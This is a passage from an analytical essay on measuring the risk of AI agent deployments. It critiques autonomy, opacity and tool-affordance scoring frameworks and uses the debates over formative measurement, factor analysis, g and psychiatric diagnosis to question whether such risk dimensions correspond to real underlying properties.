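The weights γ set how much each indicator contributes to the construct, and ζ is everything else that goes into it. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) distinguishes this model from a composite, which has no ζ because the formula defines the score completely.

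We can tell which kind of measure we have by asking what causes what. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, quotes a textbook's answer for socioeconomic status, which is that people have a high status because they are wealthy or well educated, not the other way round. In the same way, the refund agent becomes more autonomous because the shop raises its refund limit.

Edwards's example of a reflective construct is also autonomy, but it is the autonomy employees feel they have in their jobs. One feeling can plausibly cause a person's answers to several questionnaire items, such as "Making my own decisions". An agent's settings are different, because somebody chooses each of them.

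One could object that the settings also have a common cause, the shop owner's trust in AI. A trusting owner might set a high refund limit, skip the reviews and let the agent start cases unprompted. These settings would then correlate across shops, and a factor analysis might find a single factor behind them. But that factor would be the owner's trust, which is not a property of the agent.

A reflective model predicts how its indicators correlate, so data on four or more of them can show that it is wrong. A formative model allows any correlations between its indicators. Rent and groceries, for example, both count towards a household's spending whether or not they rise together. Edwards cites Bollen and Lennox's 1991 article, among others, for the point that formative indicators need not correlate.

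Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, is high when indicators correlate positively. The parts of a total don't have to correlate, so a low alpha is no objection to one. Factor analysis can't test a total either, because it is used to find latent variables that explain correlations, and a total doesn't explain any. But a low alpha doesn't show that a scale is formative. As Edwards warns, the scale may be a badly designed reflective one.

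We can still criticise a total on other grounds. Kruasom recommends checking whether the indicators cover the whole construct, whether each is relevant, how the total relates to other variables, and how much the total changes when we leave an indicator out. We should also check which indicators affect the total most, since equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose the shop adds up points for the refund limit and points for starting cases unprompted. If the two scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1 across the shop's agents, their variances are 9 and 1, so the refund limit accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the total.

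### Is a total a measurement?

Edwards thinks researchers should abandon formative measurement. One of his objections is that a cause has to be distinct from its effect, so if the refund limit is part of the agent's autonomy, it can't also cause that autonomy. Another is that the formative equation has no error term for the individual indicators, which would be right only if everyone recorded incomes or refund limits perfectly. He also compares a formative score to a survey question that asks about three things at once, because we can't tell which of the three the answer refers to.

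The most serious objection for risk axes is that the weights of a formative construct depend on which of its effects researchers choose to measure. Researchers can't estimate the weights from the indicators alone, so they have to add at least two measures of the construct's effects. The resulting construct may not be the one they had in mind, a problem known as interpretational confounding. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007), argue that this problem is particularly relevant to formative measurement. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* illustrates it with a model that builds socioeconomic status from income, education, occupational prestige and wealth, and uses depression and prosociality (helpfulness to others) as the effects. With other effects, the four weights could be quite different, though the construct would still be called socioeconomic status.

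The same could happen with AI agents. Researchers who estimated weights for autonomy from wrongful refunds and disputed payments would probably give most of the weight to the agent's refund limit. If they used leaked records and privacy complaints instead, access to customer data would probably get the most weight.

Bollen (2007) replied that the statistical model is at fault, not the type of indicator. Interpretational confounding, he argued, arises when researchers misspecify the causal relationships and the model has too little information to expose the mistake. If the model is right, the problem doesn't occur. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox maintained their original conclusions in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* (2007). Bollen defended formative indicators again, with Diamantopoulos, in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (2017).

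Bollen's reply is convincing if the construct is something more than its indicators and affects the outcomes as a unit, because then there is a correct model to find. It is unclear whether autonomy meets these conditions. If refund limits directly affect overpayments and data access directly affects leaks, the correct model doesn't contain autonomy. For such cases, Edwards recommends relating the components to the outcomes directly and dropping the construct, which is then only a label for the components together.

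A framework's designers can avoid the statistical problem by fixing the weights in advance. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or other authority decides what the construct consists of, as in professional accreditation. A regulator may reasonably define a highly autonomous agent this way, but the definition is not evidence that such agents are dangerous.

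### Autonomy

The best behavioural evidence on autonomy comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each of the agent's actions unless they switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

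These two figures are hard to fit on a single scale. If one latent property drove both, automatic approval should rise with it and interruptions should fall. But experienced users who gave the agent more autonomy interrupted it almost twice as often.

Giving interruptions a positive loading is a doubtful way to keep the single scale. Users have little reason to interrupt an agent that already waits for their approval at every step, so more interruptions could indicate more autonomy. But Anthropic also found that its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, and interprets this as staff granting the agent more autonomy. It would be odd for interventions to indicate more autonomy among customers and less among employees.

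A better explanation, which Anthropic favours, is that people change how they supervise the agent. New users check actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Checking beforehand and stepping in are two kinds of control, and a user can have a lot of one and little of the other. The five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* don't fit this well. Someone who lets every action through but often redirects the agent resembles an observer (level 5) in how little they check beforehand and a collaborator (level 2) in how often they step in.

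Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also pushed new users towards manual approval, so part of the trend may only reflect people eventually changing a setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who give up after ten. And an interruption isn't always an attempt to take back control. Anthropic used its model to classify 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32 per cent to users supplying corrections or missing technical context, but 17 per cent to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 per cent to users having had enough help to continue alone.

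An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could give users similar tasks, randomly assign automatic or manual approval, and see whether automatic approval itself leads to more interruptions. They couldn't simply extend the old trend, because the setting no longer just records a user's choice. An automated check now replaces the user's approval by default on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

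Indicators of autonomy also move in opposite directions as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, which suggests that agents have more autonomy on complex tasks. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted the agent more often on complex tasks, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, which suggests less autonomy. The figures cover different products, so they may not conflict within any one deployment.

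Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divides autonomy differently, into planning decisions (what to do) and execution decisions (how to do it). A classifier attributed each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. The agent in a typical session therefore has low autonomy in planning and high autonomy in execution.

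This difference is compatible with a single dimension, because planning may be harder to hand over than execution, just as some questions in a mathematics exam are harder than others though all of them test mathematics. If delegation is a single dimension, users who hand over more of the planning should also tend to hand over more of the execution. Some evidence suggests that aspects of delegation increase together. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

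Autonomy is therefore probably a bundle of partly related properties. Anthropic describes it as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. Some frameworks include more. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* assesses autonomy by inspecting code, and under its scheme the refund agent could count as more autonomous if the shop gave it another tool, even if a manager still approved every step.

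### Opacity

In a 2016 article, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies keep the workings of their systems secret. Most people lack the technical literacy to understand code even when they can see it. And some machine-learning models work in ways that even specialists can't follow.

A system can be opaque for only one of these reasons. A supplier may keep a short list of refund rules secret, although any customer could understand it. A developer may publish every parameter of a large neural network without enabling anyone to explain its decisions. A 200-line refund program may be clear to a programmer but meaningless to the shop's manager.

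The three sources of opacity also have different remedies. Publishing the program reduces secrecy, but it doesn't teach customers to read code or make a neural network easier to follow. If a single property were behind all three, a change in it should affect them all.

The three sources of opacity could still rise together in practice. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their most capable models, which may also be the hardest to understand. A survey of deployments might then find that secrecy and complexity are strongly correlated. But a law that forced companies to publish their models would break the correlation without making any model simpler. No study seems to have scored the same deployments on all three sources. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that most developers of agents share little information about safety, evaluations and societal impacts, but this is evidence only about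 secrecy.

Opacity also depends on technical literacy, which is a property of the person rather than the system. An employee who can read the refund agent's logs may understand why it refused a request, while the customer sees only the refusal. So the agent has no single level of opacity unless we specify whose understanding we mean.

Adding the three sources of opacity together may be the wrong way to combine them. Suppose a customer who wants to know why the agent refused a refund has to obtain the information, read it and trace the decision in it. With one system, the customer has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each step. If the chances are independent, the customer gets an explanation 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). With another system, the customer always succeeds at the first two steps but never at the third, and so never gets an explanation. Adding the chances gives 1.5 for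 the first system and 2 for the second, which makes the second look more transparent.

### Affordances

Affordances and permissions are the easiest of the three to observe. An auditor can list the refund agent's tools and test whether it can issue a refund of 501 dollars. The auditor doesn't need a latent variable to explain why the agent can look up orders.

We can also use the list to say which of two agents has more affordances if one can do everything the other can and more. Often, though, each can do something the other can't. One may be able to issue refunds, for example, and the other to read customers' messages. If each of ten tools were present or absent at random, we could rank only about 11 per cent of pairs of agents this way (2 × 0.75¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰). Suppliers sell tools in packages, so the true share is probably higher. To rank the rest, we need to decide how much each tool counts.

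*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes weights for the tools that agents use at financial institutions. A tool counts 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it takes irreversible actions, such as wire transfers. One wire-transfer tool therefore counts as much as ten tools that only read internal data. The order of the four classes is plausible, but the ten-to-one ratio is a choice.

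They then combine the tools with scores for impact (1 to 10) and autonomy (1 to 5). The simplest formula is impact × autonomy + tools. They reject it because an agent with a large number of harmless tools could get a very high score. They cap the tool score at 20 and take a weighted average:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Two of the 17 agents in their simulation change places as a result. One indexes documents with 60 read-only tools, and the other values collateral for loans.

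| | Impact × autonomy | Tools before cap | Simple sum | Capped and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document indexer | 2 × 1 | 30 | 32 | 9.2 |
| Collateral valuation agent | 7 × 3 | 8 | 29 | 15.8 |

Narayanan and Nagaraj consider the second order correct, since the indexer can't change anything. Someone worried about leaks could defend the first order, because an agent that reads 60 sources can combine information that no single source reveals. The cap doesn't settle the order either, because the indexer would rank higher again if impact × autonomy made up less than about 39 per cent of the average instead of 60.

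The cap also doesn't entirely achieve its purpose, because adding tools can still lift an agent's tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that the number of tools alone can never do this, since tools contribute at most 8 points and the middle tier starts at 15.2. That is true of an agent whose other scores are close to zero, but an agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 already has 9 points, and 40 read-only tools would take it to 17.

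### Averages and highest scores

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* covers much more than tools. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority (what the agent may do), blast radius (how many people a failure could affect), reversibility and data sensitivity. It then uses the average and the highest score to assign a risk tier. An agent is low risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5, medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high risk if any score is 3 or it is at level 5 of the user-role scale.

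Under these rules, the average never changes an agent's tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier. ARC therefore sets the tier by the highest score alone, although its designers say the average helps to separate medium from low risk.

They have a good reason for using the highest score, because many harmless features shouldn't cancel out one dangerous one. In their illustration, a decision support system that handles regulated medical or financial data averages only 1.42 but goes into the high tier because it scores 3 for data sensitivity.

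The disadvantage is that agents reach the high tier easily. If an agent had a one-in-ten chance of scoring 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, independently of the others, it would have a 72 per cent chance of being in the high tier (1 − 0.9¹²). A single careless rating of 3 would also put it there, whereas averaging the scores would reduce the effect of the mistake. In ARC's illustration, four of seven types of agent are in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier.

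The rule might not distinguish the shop's two agents. The calculator agent goes into the high tier because it works at level 5, so it may need approval from the company's board. The refund agent goes there too if the power to issue refunds counts as "full transaction execution authority", which scores 3. Oddly, ARC's example transaction agent scores only 1 for action authority, the score for agents that can only read or advise, which puts it in the medium tier.

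An organisation with many agents in the high tier might use the average or the sum to decide which to inspect first, but it would then need to choose weights. In ARC's examples, the tool-using agent has a sum of 25 and the physical agent, such as a self-driving car or surgical robot, has 23. An organisation that cares most about injuries could reasonably double the weights of action authority, blast radius and reversibility. One that cares most about leaks could double those of data sensitivity, aggregation risk (what the agent could infer by combining data) and data egress (the ways data can get out).

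| Weights | Tool-using agent | Physical agent | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 25 | 23 | tool-using agent |
| Injury-related dimensions doubled | 31 | 32 | physical agent |
| Data-related dimensions doubled | 32 | 27 | tool-using agent |

The order can change even with equal weights, because the scores 1, 2 and 3 are ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without giving the distances between them. Averaging assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, and that a step on one dimension is worth the same as a step on another. The assumption of equal steps is doubtful for ARC's blast radius levels, which run from a single user to a team or department, and then to the whole enterprise or the public. The first step might add 50 people and the second a million.

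Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 5 instead keeps their order but puts the physical agent ahead. It scores at the top level on four dimensions and the tool-using agent on two, so their sums become 31 and 29. If we number the levels 1, 2 and 4, both agents get 27. The highest-score rule avoids assuming equal steps, but it still treats a 3 for long-term memory and a 3 for irreversible actions as equally serious.

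Some comparisons don't depend on any of these choices. If one agent scores at least as high as another on every dimension, and higher on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights and any numbering that keeps the levels in order. This is true of 12 of the 21 pairs among ARC's seven types of agent, and one more pair has identical scores. Ranking the other eight pairs, including the tool-using agent and the physical agent, requires deciding how bad a data leak is compared with an injury.

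## If a factor analysis finds a few factors, do those factors exist?

Factor analysis calculates dimensions and weights from the correlations among many measured features, which seems to remove the need to choose them by hand. But a factor can fit the correlations well even when no single property corresponds to it. Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that one general factor affects people's scores across mental tests.

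### From correlations to factors

Suppose researchers survey 100 customer-service agents and record four features of each: its refund limit, the share of refunds it pays without review, how many customer records it can read, and how long it keeps them. Two of these features concern money and two concern data. The researchers first calculate the correlation between every pair of features. These figures are invented:

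| | Refund limit | Unreviewed refunds | Readable records | Storage time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Unreviewed refunds | 0.68 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Readable records | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Storage time | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1 |

Next they look for loadings that reproduce the table. If there is only one factor, the predicted correlation between two features is the product of their loadings. The best single factor here gives every feature a loading of 0.66, so the predicted correlation is 0.44 for every pair. That is too low for a pair of money features and too high for a money feature paired with a data feature.

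With two factors, the prediction is the sum of two products, one for each factor. Loadings of (0.8, 0.2) for the money features and (0.2, 0.8) for the data features reproduce the table exactly:

two money features: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

a money feature and a data feature: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The researchers might call the factors "financial power" and "data access". These names are their interpretation of the loadings, since the calculation produces only numbers.

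Adding factors never makes the fit worse, so the researchers also need a rule for when to stop. Many analysts look at the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which give the variance of successive components (weighted sums of the features) in units of one feature's variance. Here the eigenvalues are 2.32, 1.04, 0.32 and 0.32. A popular rule is to keep one factor for each eigenvalue above 1, which gives two. But if the four lower correlations had been 0.36 instead of 0.32, the second eigenvalue would have been 0.96, and analysts using the rule would have kept only one factor. In a sample of 100 agents, chance can easily produce a difference of 0.04. Other analysts plot the eigenvalues and judge by eye where the curve flattens. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), admits that he can offer his students only such rules of thumb.

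People often confuse components with factors because the numbers look similar (Bartholomew, 2009, *Factor analysis or principal components analysis?*). You can calculate components for any data, because they are only sums of the features. A factor model is a claim that a few latent variables account for all the correlations, and data can contradict it.

Even a model that passes this test may describe individual cases badly. *Refactor Analysis* (Hardy, 2026) compared two ways of judging one-factor models on 200 public datasets of two-valued answers, such as right or wrong. The usual measures, which assess how well the model reproduces the correlations, agreed closely with one another. But they were only weakly related to how well the model could reconstruct the answers themselves, especially answers held back from the analysis. A survey of yes-or-no facts about deployments could have the same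 problem.

### Rotation and general intelligence

Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He explained this with a general factor, g, that affects every subject, plus a specific factor for each subject. If he was right, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on g, so for any four tests

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

because both sides equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄, and the same is true if we pair the tests in any other way. The invented table fails this check, since 0.68 × 0.68 is about 0.46 and 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. According to Shalizi, Spearman's original data came close enough to passing, but larger and more varied collections of tests did not, and hardly anyone now defends the theory in its original form.

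In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described test scores with several "primary" abilities instead, such as verbal ability and word fluency. Choosing between such descriptions is hard because anyone can rotate the factors. For instance, we can replace the two factors in the example with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2 to keep the scale the same. The loadings change in the same way, so a money feature's loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 become (0.8 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.71 and (0.8 − 0.2)/√2 = 0.42.

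| | Financial power | Data access | General factor | Money versus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each money feature | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Each data feature | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

The predicted correlation between a money feature and a data feature is now 0.50 − 0.18, which is again 0.32, and all the other predictions also stay the same. Each feature is like a point on a map, and the factors are like the map's north–south and east–west lines. Turning the lines changes every coordinate but doesn't move any of the points. So the same survey supports either conclusion, that agents differ in two kinds of power or that they differ mainly in general riskiness.

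The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made this a central argument of *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, because they treated a mathematical summary as a thing in the head. He argued that g has no special claim to exist, since rotating the factors can make it disappear without losing any information.

In *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)* (1995), the psychologist John Carroll replies that specialists don't make this mistake, or needn't. He describes factors as sources of variance, and says that a causal reading of a factor is only a hypothesis that later research has to confirm or refute. He also denies that every rotation is equally good. He argues that the "simple structure" Thurstone looked for, in which each test has high loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the rest, makes it clearer what each test measures.

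We get simple structure in the example if we let the factors correlate. The money features then load 0.82 on financial power and zero on data access, and the data features do the reverse. The two factors correlate at 0.47. We can explain that correlation with a higher-order general factor, which accounts for 47 per cent of the variance that the features share if both factors depend on it equally. Carroll points out that Thurstone himself came to accept a higher-order g. Gould had written that such a g rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in test scores. Carroll estimated that it accounts for about half of the shared variance in a typical test.

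Carroll is right on this point. The existence of a rotation with or without g isn't evidence for or against g. But simple structure is a preference for tidy descriptions, and the causes of test scores may not be tidy. Carroll also accepts that the choice of tests can affect the result, so a g extracted from mostly verbal tests may lean towards verbal ability. Similarly, a survey with ten questions about an agent's access to money and two about its access to data would probably produce a general factor that was mainly about money.

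A factor can also be a good summary without being a cause. Shalizi reduced ten attributes of car models, including price, weight and horsepower, to two components that describe 83 per cent of the variance. The leading one is roughly the car's size, and the other runs from minivans to sports cars. Both help someone buying a car. But an engineer can adjust "size" only by changing the wheelbase, the engine or some other part. A formal test also rejected the hypothesis that two factors account for all the correlations.

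### Correlation without a common cause

A large first factor is weak evidence of a common cause. Shalizi generated a thousand random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. Correlations in real data must have some cause, but the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that it needn't be common to all the tests.

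#### Thomson's dice

For Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, he and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and added up different sets of dice to get each boy's scores on ten imaginary tests. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. The score on one test, for instance, came from 20 dice and the score on another from 21, with 5 in common, so the expected correlation between them was

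5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244

Spearman tested for a general factor by checking whether the columns of a correlation table were nearly proportional, in which case the correlation between columns would be about 1. The correlations between Thomson's columns averaged 1.04 after Spearman's correction for sampling error, so his dice data easily met this criterion. Thomson also calculated that his theoretical correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set of tests with a true general factor. Telling the two apart would have required testing more than a thousand boys.

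Thomson had arranged the overlaps deliberately, and he acknowledged this when Spearman objected. His later versions, which Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, describes, leave the overlaps to chance. Imagine a pool of 1,000 independent causes, all equally important, and let each test draw on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will have about 250 causes in common, so their correlation will be about 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the pool, the expected correlation is

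√(p₁ × p₂)

This is a product of √p₁ and √p₂, which is exactly what a single factor with those loadings would produce.

With eight tests that each use half the pool, the first component has a variance of 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5 out of a total of 8, which is 56 per cent. Yet only about one cause in 256, or four in the whole pool, affects all eight tests, and together these four account for less than 1 per cent of the variance in any test. Shalizi got a similar result with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests. In his first run, one factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject the one-factor model. Over a thousand runs, the average was 29 per cent. He notes that his simulation is too successful in one way, because the statistical test does reject the one-factor model for real intelligence tests.

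Risk ratings could easily work like Thomson's dice, because one fact, such as the refund agent's limit, can count towards several axes. If an assessor rated deployments on eight axes, and each axis used a random half of the same 40 independent facts, the axes would again correlate at about 0.5. One "general risk" component would then account for about 56 per cent of the variance, even though only the scoring connected the facts.

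Risk researchers can check this much more easily than Thomson could, because people wrote the scoring rules. Suppose an autonomy score adds up nine equally weighted facts, an impact score adds up four, and three of the facts count towards both. If the facts are independent, the overlap alone produces a correlation of 3 / √(9 × 4) = 0.5. If the researchers observe 0.5, they don't need a latent variable to explain it.

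Tredoux objects that if each of Thomson's causes can help with any test, each is already a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only replaced one g with many small ones. He also complains that Thomson never explained how a mind would select the right causes for a task. These are fair objections to a theory of the mind, but they matter less for risk ratings, where we know that the refund limit affects several scores because assessors consider it when they set each one. And calling 40 unrelated facts "pieces of general risk" would not give the shop a single thing to change. *Measuring mental capacity* makes the wider point that Spearman's and Thomson's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

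#### Mutualism

Thomson's model has difficulty explaining some findings about people. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), list three objections from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks but correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tasks correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, although we should expect broad impairment if abilities have overlapping causes.

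Van der Maas and colleagues suggest instead that abilities help each other to develop. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make memory more efficient. They borrow their equations from ecology, where biologists use them for species that benefit one another. Each ability xᵢ grows until it settles at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

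They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits K were independent of one another, and every M was 0.05. Solving the equations for this case gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every ability therefore includes the sum of the limits, so any two abilities correlate at about 0.51. In the simulation, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. When van der Maas and colleagues made the helping effects stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, they got four factors with a general factor above them, much like the structure Carroll describes.

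The sum of the limits is not a common cause in Spearman's sense. One person may have a high sum because of exceptional memory and another because of exceptional language ability.

Features of a deployment could also strengthen each other. If the shop gives its agent access to more customer records, the agent may settle more cases without help. The owner may then trust it with a higher refund limit, which may make it worthwhile to connect the agent to the stock system too. After a year of this, agents that have a lot of one feature will tend to have a lot of the others.

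#### Process overlap

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory, which resembles Thomson's earlier model. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain it, all mental tests draw on one pool of general processes, and tests of the same kind, such as verbal tests, also share more specific ones. The general processes make all tests correlate, and the specific ones make similar tests cluster. Kovacs and Conway think the general processes mostly control attention and can act as a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of a problem will fail it even with an excellent vocabulary.

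Human review could be a bottleneck of this kind for an AI agent. If a manager has to approve everything the refund agent does, its speed, reach and power to make irreversible changes will all be low, whatever tools it has. Across many shops, these features would correlate because review limits them all.

The theory also affects what a total score means. Kovacs and Conway, in *What Is IQ?*, redefine IQ as a formative index of several abilities rather than a latent trait. A published reply, *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, suggests that the source of the correlations might be formative in biology but is probably reflective in psychology. That is, many separate features of the brain could add up to one capacity, which could then affect all the test scores. Similarly, a dozen settings might jointly determine how long an AI agent runs before anyone looks at its work, and that time might affect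 the size of every kind of mistake.

### How a factor could earn belief

None of these models shows that g is a fiction. Thomson himself called that conclusion hasty and illogical. A defender of g can reply that scientists often infer things before they can observe them. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors from the proportions of different kinds of peas, and biologists later located such factors on chromosomes. Later observations could justify belief in a statistical factor in the same way.

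Replication is the easiest kind of support to get. If researchers in several countries surveyed different kinds of agent with different questions and kept finding the same factor, that factor probably wouldn't be an accident of one sample. But replication can't rule out the rival explanations, because overlapping causes and mutual effects would also produce the same factor every time.

Intervention is more informative. If capability is the common cause of several risk scores, replacing an agent's underlying model with a better one should raise all of them while the agent's settings stay the same. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists, who can't copy a person and exchange one part. The AI researchers would need to measure what the agent does rather than ask assessors to rate it, because assessors who know the new model is better might give higher scores for that reason alone.

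With independent causal evidence, researchers could identify the factor without using the correlations that suggested it. This has been difficult for g. Van der Maas and colleagues write that candidates such as mental speed, working memory and brain size play a major role in intelligence, but that there is no general agreement that any one of them is the single cause of g. Carroll thought that researchers had begun to find evidence of a physical basis for g, but he noted that specialists still disagreed about whether it was one trait or a composite of several. For a risk factor, the candidate causes would be better known, such as the supplier's default settings or the owner's trust in AI, and an investigator could look for them directly.

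### Differences between deployments and changes within one

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that even a real common cause of differences between people may not cause anything within one person. A factor may explain why one person does better than another on a set of tests, but that doesn't show that the factor is something inside that person that they use to solve problems. To support a claim about one person, researchers would need to measure that person repeatedly and check whether their scores on the different tests rise and fall together.

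The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual will probably make more mistakes. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues observe in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) that psychologists who study general mechanisms and those who study differences between individuals still largely work apart, which makes it easier to confuse the two kinds of correlation.

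Suppose a survey of shops finds that agents with high autonomy scores pay fewer wrongful refunds per thousand requests, probably because owners give more freedom to agents that have performed well. An owner who therefore raised a poor agent's refund limit from 100 to 500 dollars would probably lose more money. The survey compared good agents that had high limits with bad agents that had low ones, so it didn't measure what happens when one agent's limit changes.

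For the same reason, raising one agent's autonomy need not change the other features on the same factor. Across shops, owners' trust may explain why agents with high refund limits also have access to many records. But if an owner raises only the refund limit, the agent doesn't gain access to more records.

So a regulator who wants to know what happens when companies make their agents more autonomous needs measurements of the same deployments before and after the change, preferably with a comparison group that didn't change.

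### What happened in psychiatry

Chin cites psychiatric diagnosis as a precedent for describing AI risks by dimensions. Psychiatrists have moved partly toward dimensions, but their experience gives reason to be cautious about both categories and dimensions.

In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association rewrote its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) with explicit criteria, largely so that different psychiatrists would give the same patient the same diagnosis. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued in a 2010 article that people then forgot how provisional these categories were. Researchers recruited patients by DSM diagnosis, as funding bodies and journals expected, and drug companies tested treatments for the listed disorders. This made it hard to discover that a category was wrong. A study that compares patients who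 meet the criteria for depression with healthy people can't show that "depression" covers several conditions, or that it shares its causes with anxiety.

The criteria also allow very different patients to have the same diagnosis. A diagnosis of major depression requires five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, so two patients can have only one symptom in common. Autonomy levels could create a similar problem. If regulators require incident reports to give an agent's level, and researchers use those reports to study risk, the researchers will be able to compare levels but may lack the details needed to replace the levels.

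Because psychiatric diagnoses overlap, some researchers looked for dimensions and found a general factor that resembles g. In 2014 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues analysed the symptoms of about 1,000 people from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. People with symptoms of one disorder tended to have symptoms of others, and the team proposed a single dimension of general psychopathology, which they called p. People who scored higher on p had more difficulty in their lives, more mental illness in their families, and signs of poorer brain function early in life.

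These associations show that p isn't just a product of one questionnaire. They don't show what p is, because a total of many separate problems would also be associated with a difficult life. Some researchers think p reflects a tendency to negative emotion, and others think it is only an index of severity. Network theorists think that symptoms cause one another. For example, someone who sleeps badly becomes tired, can't concentrate, falls behind at work and starts to worry, which makes it harder to sleep. Riet van Bork and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network like this can produce a general factor, as a common cause can.

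In a trial published in 2017 by Daniel Freeman and colleagues, 3,755 university students with insomnia received either online sleep therapy or usual care. The therapy improved sleep and also reduced paranoia and hallucinations, which it didn't directly address. We would expect this if poor sleep helps cause those symptoms. A defender of p could answer that the therapy lowered general psychopathology, and that this improved all the symptoms. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to look at which symptoms change first and whether the others improve when sleep doesn't.

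### Telling the explanations apart for AI deployments

Researchers have run factor analyses on the test scores of language models, but a survey of deployments would raise the question of causes again, and correlations alone are unlikely to answer it. Shalizi suggests another use of the data in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). If a single factor and random noise determine every score, the deployments' noise-free scores must lie along a line, however many features the researchers record. If many causes determine the scores, as in Thomson's model, the noise-free scores can scatter in every direction. Averaging several measurements of each deployment would remove much of the noise and show which pattern fits better. But this check can't rule out Spearman's own theory, in which each test also has a stable specific factor, because those factors would scatter the scores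 too.

The explanations give clearer predictions about what happens when something is changed. In this table, "common cause" means that one property affects all the features, "overlap" means that the same facts count towards several scores, and "mutual effects" means that the features influence one another.

| | Common cause | Overlap | Mutual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the axes so that no fact counts twice | correlations remain | correlations disappear | correlations remain |
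| Change one feature | other features stay the same | every score that uses it changes at once | other features follow over time |
| Change the suspected common cause | all features change | there is no such cause to change | there is no such cause to change |
| Compare new deployments with old ones | similar correlations | similar correlations | weaker correlations among the new ones |

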